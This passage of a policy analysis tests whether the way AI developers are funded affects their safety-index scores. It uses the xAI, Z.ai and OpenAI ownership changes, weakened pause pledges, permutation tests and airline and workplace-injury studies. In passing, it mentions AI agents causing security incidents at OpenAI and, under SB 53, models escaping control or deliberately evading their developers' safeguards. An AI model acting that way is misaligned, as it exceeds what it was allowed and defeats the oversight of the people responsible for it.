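Anthropic and Meta differ in their founders, customers and much else besides funding, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of funding. Comparing xAI's 2025 and 2026 scores avoids most of this problem. If a company's founding culture adds half a point to its score in both years, it doesn't affect the change between them.

Scores also move for reasons that affect every company, such as a new reviewer on the panel. Developers with unchanged funding show roughly how large those movements were, so the estimate is:

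effect of the funding change = change in the developer's score − average change where funding stayed the same

The estimate is right only if nothing else happened to that developer in the same months and changes to the rating affected all the companies equally. Companies also don't change their funding at random. A lab that is running short of cash may look for a buyer and cut back on safety testing for the same reason, and its score would fall even if the new owner did no harm.

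| Developer | What changed | Score before | Score after | Change | Compared with all unchanged developers | Compared with those from the same country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Restructured, October 2025 | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Z.ai | Listed its shares, January 2026 | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | −0.14 | +0.09 |
| xAI | Bought by SpaceX, February 2026 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | −0.42 | −0.57 |

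The comparison of xAI and Z.ai with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba runs from Winter 2025 to Summer 2026. The comparison for OpenAI starts in Summer 2025 and leaves out Alibaba, which the Index did not yet cover.

xAI's fall is larger than the usual change between editions, whichever developers you compare it with. It isn't unique, though. DeepSeek fell by 0.55 over the same period with no change in its funding.

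### xAI under SpaceX

Elon Musk announced on February 2, 2026, that SpaceX had bought xAI. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX and xAI in $1tn mega deal*. Investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, and some executives could take cash instead, as Outlook Business' *SpaceX Acquires xAI* reports. Most of xAI's funders therefore became part-owners of its new parent and kept their interest in fast growth.

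SpaceX is not the kind of parent company described in the pro-Big Tech version of the hypothesis. *SpaceX absorbs xAI in $1.25T merger ahead of record IPO* (BetaNews, 2026) puts SpaceX's estimated 2025 profit at $8 billion. xAI raised $20 billion in a single funding round in January, so that profit would have covered less than half of the round. Isidore (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX acquires xAI, merging his two most ambitious companies*, suggests the merger could be a sign of how much cash xAI needs to compete.

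SpaceX then raised money from outside investors itself, selling shares to the public in June at $135 each, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). xAI had exchanged one group of investors for another, who now funded it through SpaceX, a profitable business but a much smaller one than Google's. xAI's low score is therefore weak evidence against the idea that a rich parent lets an AI unit be patient.

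The fall fits the opposite version better, but the merger is a weak test of that version, which attributes the decline to parent-company executives with other priorities. Musk already led both companies before the deal. Keeping the same leader does make the before-and-after comparison cleaner.

Some of xAI's problems also began before the merger. According to BetaNews, investigations into sexualised images made with Grok were already under way in several jurisdictions when the deal closed. xAI also stopped answering the Index's survey, which may have lowered its score.

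Its safety framework allows a more precise check because reviewers in both editions graded the same document, dated August 20, 2025. The grade still fell from D+ to D, and SpaceX cannot have caused that by changing the text. The panel may have become stricter or expected progress that did not come.

The Future of Life Institute also listed the acquisition in the evidence on company structure that it gave the reviewers, so some of them may have lowered xAI's governance grade because of the deal, before it had any effect on safety. The drop in that grade accounts for 0.08 to 0.20 points of the fall in xAI's overall score. Without that drop, the score would still have fallen by at least 0.3 points.

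The reviewers did not blame SpaceX for the weaknesses they criticised. The evidence also ended on June 3, four months after the merger, and a new owner may need longer than that to change how a lab tests its models.

### Z.ai's share listing

Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Private investors and its own sales had funded it until then, and the listing added public shareholders who could sell if growth disappointed them. If that pressure had made the company less careful, its grades should have fallen where DeepSeek's and Alibaba's did not.

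| Domain, Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D+ to F | D to F | D to F |
| Current Harms | D to C- | D+ to D- | D+ to C- |
| Safety Frameworks | D- to D- | F to F | F to D- |
| Existential Safety | F to F | F to F | F to F |
| Governance & Accountability | D to F | D to F | D+ to D- |
| Information Sharing | C- to D | C- to D- | D+ to D |

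All three companies' scores fell in the same three domains, so the cause was probably something they had in common. Z.ai's score improved in Current Harms. The listing may still have had a small effect, but it isn't needed to explain these grades.

Z.ai answered the survey both times, so its scores avoid one complication that affects xAI's. But it skipped the section on whistleblowing in 2026, which probably didn't help its governance grade. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk. Half a year later, reviewers still saw little engagement with the subject and called the company's reliance on government guidance "complete passivity". Preparing to sell shares may have left Z.ai less time for such a plan, but DeepSeek and Alibaba received the same criticism.

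### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI changed the terms on which investors fund it. Its old for-profit company capped what investors could earn, and OpenAI's nonprofit controlled that company. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the for-profit into a public benefit corporation and end the nonprofit's control of it. Its leaders said they needed the change to attract more investment. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in, and in May 2025 the nonprofit's chairman said it would keep control.

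OpenAI completed the rest of the plan in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new corporation and received a stake worth about $130 billion. The committee that oversees safety and security across the company stayed with the Foundation.

OpenAI's last score from before its restructuring was 2.10, in Summer 2025. Reviewers already knew about the restructuring when they gave it 2.31 in Winter 2025, because evidence for that edition ran until November 8. OpenAI scored 2.28 in Summer 2026, a gain of 0.18 points since Summer 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta gained the same on average over that period.

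The Winter reviewers thought a public benefit corporation was better than a purely for-profit one. That is a generous standard for OpenAI, which had not been purely for-profit before. OpenAI's governance grade fell from C+ to C in Summer 2026, when reviewers complained that its whistleblowing record did not match its policy.

OpenAI's steady score suggests that looser terms for investors did no visible harm within about seven months. OpenAI also stayed independent throughout, so its score cannot show what would happen if a company like Microsoft bought it outright.

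### The retreat from pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to stop. Two of these developers belong to each funding group, even though funding should matter most for this kind of promise, because stopping costs money.

| Developer | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models if safety measures fall behind | February 2026: delay as needed, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead" |
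| OpenAI | First framework: deploy only models whose risk is "medium" or below after safeguards | April 2025: halt development at the highest risk level until safeguards are specified, but possibly relax requirements if a competitor releases a risky model without them |
| Google DeepMind | Earlier versions: "put on hold further deployment" or development | April 2026: release a model once "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable |
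| Meta | 2025: "we will stop development" if a critical risk cannot be mitigated | April 2026: the Chief AI Officer or a director may require more tests or safeguards before approving a model |

Anthropic explained its change by arguing that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, and that if one holds back while the others continue, the result could be worse than if none had held back. The argument has some force, because a careful lab that stops may hand the lead to a careless one. But every leading developer can make the same argument about the others, so if they all act on it, none will stop.

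OpenAI can use its exception only if it publicly acknowledges that it is relaxing its requirements, the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Supporters of independent labs hope for this sort of protection, although the trust's existence did not stop Anthropic from dropping the original promise.

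OpenAI weakened its pledge six months before it completed its restructuring, so the new structure cannot have caused the change, though the wish to attract investors could have. Google DeepMind and Meta revised their pledges without any change of owner. xAI was still independent when it wrote in its framework that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a test has found.

Shortly before most of these revisions, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve published frameworks (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The eight came from three of the five independent labs (Anthropic, OpenAI and Magic), four of the six Big Tech divisions (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA), and G42, which fits neither group. Conditions for halting deployment were a little more common among the Big Tech divisions (five of six) than among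 the independent labs (three of five).

METR's December 2025 count is partly out of date, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have replaced the framework versions it used. It also records only whether a framework contains such conditions. Microsoft and NVIDIA are on the list, although SaferAI gave their pledges low marks.

The Index's grades barely reflect the retreat, although it was one of the largest changes to safety frameworks since companies began publishing them. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, the safety framework grades of Anthropic and Meta rose, Google DeepMind's fell and OpenAI's stayed the same. Reviewers graded whole documents, so outside reviews or better descriptions of threats in a longer framework can offset a weaker pledge.

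### Competition as a shared pressure

Competition is the most likely common cause of the retreat. Anthropic and OpenAI both mention competitors in their new wording, and reviewers saw the same conditional attitude in all the leading developers. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three would stop only if companies in several countries stopped at the same time, under terms that others could verify.

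Companies have not always acted as their written policies would suggest. OpenAI's written pledge is conditional, but the company later twice paused training of its most powerful models after its agents caused security incidents. A company may be willing to stop after an incident even if it no longer promises to stop beforehand.

New laws may also have contributed. California's SB-53 gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove any promise the company might not keep. This could help explain the 2026 revisions in both groups, but not OpenAI's, which came before California passed the law.

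Funding may still matter even if safety practices weakened in both groups, since each group may have responded to a different pressure. Funding could also affect the whole industry at once. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI might release models faster because they need to show investors growth, and Google and Meta might speed up to keep pace. Anthropic and OpenAI's funding would then have made all four developers less careful, but a comparison between the groups would show no difference. Subtracting the other developers' average change would not help, because it would remove the effect we want to measure.

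### What Anthropic's flotation could show

Anthropic's planned stock market listing could provide a better test than any of the three changes so far. The company was still preparing the sale, according to its November 2026 filing. Its score moved by no more than 0.03 points in either of the last two editions, so its baseline is steadier than xAI's or Z.ai's. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be the natural comparison because they have similar models and concerns about risk, unless OpenAI lists its own shares at about the same time.

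If Anthropic's score fell by 0.3 points or more while the comparison developers' scores held steady, the usual noise would be unlikely to explain the fall. A smaller fall would be hard to interpret. The next edition may also come too early to show an effect, because its evidence could include only a few weeks of trading.

A company can also change its behaviour before it lists on a stock market. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic already plays down the dangers of AI because of investors, the score from before a listing will include some of the effect. Listing could also raise the score, because stock market rules could force the company to disclose more and the Index rewards disclosure. Anthropic might then gain points for openness while spending less time on testing, so its grades for Risk Assessment and Current Harms would be more informative than the total.

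An unchanged score might mean that public shareholders don't make a lab less careful, or only that they have too little power to do so while the founders hold most of the votes. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, so xAI's grade in the next edition of the Index can serve as a second case. But xAI had changed owners only four months before the listing, so it will be difficult to separate the effects of the two events.

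## Can so few developers test the hypothesis, and what would a proper test need?

The scorecards cover too few developers to test the funding-model hypothesis, unless funding has a very large effect on safety. Chance could easily produce the gaps between independent labs and Big Tech divisions in both the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings. Economists have found links between money and safety in other industries, but they needed hundreds or thousands of observations, and they counted accidents and injuries instead of grading policies. A proper test for AI would use their methods, and new laws in California, the European Union and Illinois could supply some of the data.

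### Dealing out the labels at random

Big Tech divisions scored an average of 0.19 points more than independent labs in the Summer 2026 Index. A permutation test checks how surprising that gap is. Keeping the nine scores fixed, you give the "Big Tech" label to each possible set of three companies in turn and count how often the labeled three score at least as well as the real Big Tech divisions. If funding has nothing to do with the scores, the real three should look like three companies picked at random.

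Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba scored 2.01, 1.32 and 0.87, a total of 4.20. There are 84 ways to choose three companies from nine, and the table sorts them by the highest-scoring company in each trio.

| Highest-scoring company in the trio | Possible trios | Trios with a total of at least 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28 | 19 |
| OpenAI | 21 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 15 | 2 |
| Meta | 10 | 0 |
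| Any other | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | 84 | 30 |

Random labels would therefore put Big Tech at least this far ahead in 30 of 84 cases, or 36%. People argue for the hypothesis in both directions, so an equally large lead for the independent labs would matter just as much. Another 30 trios have totals low enough to produce one. Counting leads in either direction gives a two-sided figure of 60 in 84, or 71%. Researchers usually want this figure below 5% before they treat a difference as more than luck.

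SaferAI's ratings give a similar result. Counting G42 as an independent lab divides the twelve companies into two groups of six, and there are 924 ways to make such a split. In 205 of them (22%), the first group's lead is at least as large as the independent labs' actual lead. The two-sided figure is 44%. Leaving G42 out makes little difference, with 121 of 462 splits (26%) producing a lead at least as large as the actual one.

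A result of 36% means that gaps of this size would be common if the labels were irrelevant, so the gap is no evidence either way. The 36% is not the probability that funding has no effect. Even a very low figure would not have proved that funding caused the gap, because nobody assigned funding at random and the groups differ in other ways.

The test could only have detected a very large difference. Even on the easier one-sided test, the p-value would have fallen below 5% only if the Big Tech divisions were one of the four highest-scoring trios possible from these nine scores. They would have needed to lead by about one point, roughly five times their actual lead.

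### Comparing only American developers makes the problem worse

Among American developers, the Index covers only two Big Tech divisions and three independent labs. There are ten ways to split five companies into groups of two and three. Even if the independent labs took the top three places, a random split would match that result one time in ten, so the p-value could never fall below 10% and no set of scores could pass the 5% test.

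The real scores are far from that limit, because five of the ten splits favour the independent labs at least as much as the actual split does.

If xAI counts as a division of SpaceX, the independent labs lead by 1.14 points, the largest lead any split could give them, but the test result is still 10%. For the three Chinese developers, the lowest possible result is 33%.

### How many developers would be enough?

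A standard formula gives the number of developers needed in each group:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s* / *d*)²

Here *d* is the gap we want to detect and *s* is the standard deviation within the groups, which measures how far companies typically score from their group's average. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size *d* if it exists. In the Summer 2026 Index, *s* is about 0.9.

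| Gap to detect | Developers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.19 points (the Summer 2026 gap) | about 350 |
| 0.3 points | about 140 |
| 0.5 points | about 50 |
| 1.0 point | about 13 |

A gap of 0.3 points is a reasonable target for a test because it is about the usual change in a developer's score from one edition to the next. Detecting it would take about 280 developers, and the Index covers nine. With those nine split into groups of three and six, the equivalent calculation puts the smallest detectable gap at about 1.8 points, almost as large as the difference between Anthropic's and Alibaba's scores.

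Accounting for other differences between companies would reduce the number of developers needed. If capability, country and founding culture together explained three quarters of the variance in scores, the remaining standard deviation would be half as large, and a study would need only about 35 developers in each group. But those traits overlap too much among nine companies to estimate their effects reliably.

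### Why more editions of the Index add little

Waiting for more scores of the same developers would add little evidence, because a second score for Anthropic, for example, mostly repeats the first. Among the eight developers in both of the last two editions, the correlation between the old and new scores is 0.96.

If every pair of editions has the same correlation *r*, then *m* editions contain as much information about the gap between the groups as this many independent ones:

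*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* at 0.96, four editions are worth 4 / 3.88, or about 1.03, independent editions, and ten would be worth 1.04. The correlation between the first and latest editions is lower, at 0.84 for the six developers in both, but using it only raises the value of four editions to 1.14.

The similarity is partly deliberate. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 of the previous edition's indicators for the Summer 2026 Index, and six of the seven reviewers had served on the previous panel. This makes it easier to follow one company's progress, but any bias in the indicators or the panel also carries over.

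New editions are more useful when a developer's funding changes, but there have been only three such cases so far.

### Aren't these nearly all the frontier developers?

A critic could say that none of this matters because the Index is not a sample. Pollsters worry about chance because they question a thousand people and draw conclusions about millions. The Index already covers most of the companies that build frontier models, so the critic would argue that Big Tech's lead of 0.19 points is a fact about the industry in the summer of 2026.

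The critic is right that you don't need a permutation test if you only want to know which group had the higher average among these nine companies.

But the hypothesis is about cause and effect. It implies that Meta's AI unit would take a different amount of care over safety if investors funded it instead of an advertising business. Nobody can observe that version of Meta, so we have to estimate how it would behave from other companies. Rating every developer in the world would not solve this problem, because the other companies differ from Meta in many ways besides funding.

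Most people who care about the question also want to know about the future, such as whether a regulator should worry when a large company buys a lab. The answer therefore has to apply to developers that don't exist yet or that will change owners. The Index doesn't cover all current developers either, since it leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. Stelling and colleagues name four companies in neither scorecard that promised a safety framework and never published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute.

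### Profits and accidents at airlines

Economists faced a similar question about airlines. People had long worried that airlines short of money would skimp on maintenance and training, especially after the US government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Her 726 yearly records averaged 1.35 accidents each, or about 980 in total.

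She compared each airline's accidents per departure with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin matters because accidents are expensive, so a crash could itself lower the margin for the year in which it happened. She also accounted for flight length, experience, international routes and conditions that affected every airline in a given year.

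A margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This basic estimate was just short of statistical significance at the two-sided 5% level, even with 980 accidents in the data.

The result became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in more and less profitable years. This addresses the possibility that good managers both make money and prevent accidents. If that were the whole explanation, an airline's accident rate would not rise after its own bad years. AI has the same problem, because a developer's founding culture could shape both its funding model and its safety practice.

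The link was strongest at the smaller airlines in the sample, and there was no clear effect at the largest. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money or that regulators may watch them more closely. If AI is similar, money might affect safety more at a company like Mistral than at Google.

Earlier studies found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents. Rose thinks those studies had too little data. When she divided her own data into shorter periods, the uncertainty in her estimates doubled. The lack of a clear funding effect among nine AI developers deserves about as much weight as the findings of those earlier airline studies.

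A later study complicates her result. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes research by Madsen on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An airline close to its profit goal was more likely to have an accident, perhaps because a small saving could decide whether it reached the goal. If AI developers behave similarly, a test that checks only for a steady rise or fall in safety as finances improve could miss the effect.

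### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) had far more data for *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*. They matched official US injury records with the accounts of 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009, giving them 43,721 yearly records from individual factories, shops and other workplaces. When a company's debt was one standard deviation higher relative to its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the next year. Debt in later years did not predict injuries, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

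Their other results were less consistent. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when they compared each workplace only with itself over time.

They describe the ideal experiment as taking two identical companies, giving one of them extra money at random, and watching their injury rates. Since nobody can do that, they looked for three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

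- In 2004 the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In the financial crisis, companies whose debts happened to fall due in 2008 had trouble replacing them.
- When oil prices moved, companies that produced oil had more or less money for their other businesses.

In all three comparisons, higher cash flow went with fewer injuries. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow reduces injuries by between 8.4% and 11.9%. The financial crisis gives the least reliable comparison, because injury rates at the affected and unaffected workplaces were moving differently before it began.

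The oil case is the closest to a Big Tech division. Cohn and Wardlaw looked only at workplaces that did not produce oil but belonged to a company that did. Injuries at these workplaces fell when oil prices rose, as you would expect if the parent company spent some of its oil profits on safety elsewhere. This supports the idea that Google's search advertising could pay for more careful AI development. But the case includes only 19 oil-producing companies, and Cohn and Wardlaw warn that the results might not apply more widely.

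They also discuss an earlier study by Filer and Golbe, which reached the opposite conclusion, that indebted companies committed fewer safety violations. That study was smaller and counted violations found by inspectors rather than injuries. A company short of money might cut training or supervision in ways that cause injuries without breaking a rule. AI scorecards could similarly miss a decline in safety if a developer leaves its safety framework unchanged but gives its staff less time to test each model.

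### Profit targets and booms

Big Tech companies may also face a pressure that private labs don't. Stock market analysts forecast listed companies' profits, and a company's share price can drop sharply if it misses the forecast by even a penny. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared US companies that met or just beat these forecasts with those that missed them or beat them comfortably, using records of 868 companies from 2002 to 2011. The companies that met or just beat forecasts had higher injury rates, by roughly 12% according to the researchers' own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

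The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in optional spending. Employees may have worked faster or longer, and managers may have saved money on training and oversight. The link was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries cost companies more in compensation, and where companies depended on government contracts. Caskey and Ozel's findings give some support to the argument that a parent company's need to protect its share price can make a division less careful. They also suggest that Anthropic could face the same pressure if it listed its shares.

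Extra money can make a workplace more or less safe, depending on where it comes from. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and safety violations at American metal mines rose when metal prices went up. Stopping work for safety costs more when each tonne of metal is worth more. But when a mine received extra cash without any change in the value of its output, injuries fell.

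This distinction matters for AI because a surge in demand can give a developer more money for safety research and, at the same time, make each week of delay more expensive. A study that measured only revenue would mix the two effects and might find nothing.

These studies are more useful for their methods than for estimating the likely size of the effect in AI. An employer pays for part of the harm from an injury through lost output, insurance and the higher wages that workers want for dangerous jobs. Much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on people outside the company, which could weaken the company's financial incentive to prevent it.

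### A test for AI developers

A better study would replace the two funding labels with measures of the pressure on each developer. Anthropic had a large operating loss in 2025 and an operating profit in one quarter of 2026, yet it counts as an independent lab throughout, so the label doesn't capture the kind of change that Rose used.

| Possible pressure | Measure in the older studies | Possible measure for an AI developer |
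|---|---|---|
| Too little money to pay for safety | Operating margin, debt, sudden changes in cash | Months of spending covered by cash, or by the parent's committed budget |
| A financial target within reach | Profits close to analysts' forecasts | Funding tied to revenue targets, or the parent's quarterly profit forecast |
| A high cost of delay | Metal prices | Customer demand, or a competitor's recent launch |

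Some of these figures would be hard to get. A private lab may not publish its accounts, and a parent company's accounts may not show its AI unit's budget separately.

The study would then follow each developer every quarter:

safety outcome = developer's usual level + change common to all developers + *b* × financial pressure in the previous quarter + other measured differences + chance

The first term removes anything about a developer that stays the same, such as its founders' original aims. The second removes changes that affect every developer, such as a harder safety test, along with any effect of funding on the whole industry. The number to estimate, *b*, is how much the outcome usually changes when financial pressure on a developer rises by one unit.

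A proper test should measure what models do or how developers test them, rather than developers' written policies. Counting only serious incidents would not work, because a study would need roughly 2,400 accidents, based on Rose's basic estimate, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one she found. Failure rates on outsiders' tests are more practical, because a tester can run the same attacks thousands of times on every new model. It would also help to measure how many days outside testers had with a model before its release, since a rushed company might cut that time first. Thousands of runs would make each model's result precise, but there would still be few developers to compare.

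Researchers could also look for events like the rise in oil prices. If investors suddenly lost interest in AI, independent labs that need to raise money would have less to spend, while Google and Meta would still have their advertising income. A slump in advertising would reduce Google's and Meta's income instead. If money matters for safety, test results should get worse at the independent labs in the first case and at Google and Meta in the second. A few such events would be more informative than several more editions of the Index, but the results would still be uncertain because so few companies would be affected.

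Researchers should publish their predictions and methods before they see any results. Otherwise they could choose the grouping that suits their argument, since moving xAI alone to a different group changes which group is ahead in the Summer 2026 Index. They would state in advance how they will treat xAI and DeepSeek, which outcome matters most, and how large an effect would count as support.

A proper test would also have to state what each version of the hypothesis predicts. If the pro-Big Tech version is right, safety should suffer when a lab runs short of cash, and a parent's profits from other businesses should protect its division. If the opposite version is right, safety should suffer at a division when its parent struggles to meet a profit forecast, and the same market conditions should affect independent labs less.

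### What new laws could supply

Cohn and Wardlaw could do their study because American employers must keep injury logs and give them to the government on request. California's SB 53 is a step towards similar records for AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, developers must review their safety frameworks every year and publish any changes within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and, every three months, send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the reports on new models must describe the role of any outside evaluators, which could help researchers track how much outside testing each developer allows.

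Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include loss of control of a model that leads to injury or major property damage, and cases in which a model deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. According to the copy of the law on Counsel Stack, each report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

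None of those items is a count of users or test runs. Rose could divide accidents by departures, but a researcher with only California's reports could not tell whether a developer had more reports because it was less safe or because it had more users or test runs.

Most researchers will not be able to see the individual reports. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and developers submit their summaries of internal risks confidentially. State officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Researchers might still get access under restrictions, as Cohn and Wardlaw did when the US Bureau of Labor Statistics let them use confidential injury records on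 the condition that they did not publish figures that could identify a workplace. A similar arrangement would be harder for AI, because there are so few developers that readers could probably guess which one a result described.

Differences in reporting can distort official records as well as voluntary disclosures. Rose suspected that careful airlines reported more minor incidents than careless ones. Airlines reported almost no incidents on international flights, where the authorities were less likely to find out. In the mid-1980s, the number of reported near-collisions appeared to jump because new air traffic control software recorded them automatically. California must let members of the public report AI incidents too, so officials could check whether developers had left any out.

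The common criteria in the EU's code of practice would make safety frameworks easier to compare, but the frameworks would still record promises rather than outcomes. The code would also be a poor source for comparing the two groups, because only one of the three Big Tech divisions in the Index has signed all of it.

Illinois could fill a more important gap when audits under its SB 315 begin in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and whether it cut them short before a launch. If auditors used the same checklist each time and published the results, researchers could see whether companies kept fewer of their promises when they were short of money. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company can commit to outside audits and then pick auditors who lack expertise or independence. A good result from such an audit might reflect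 the choice of auditor more than the developer's safety practice.
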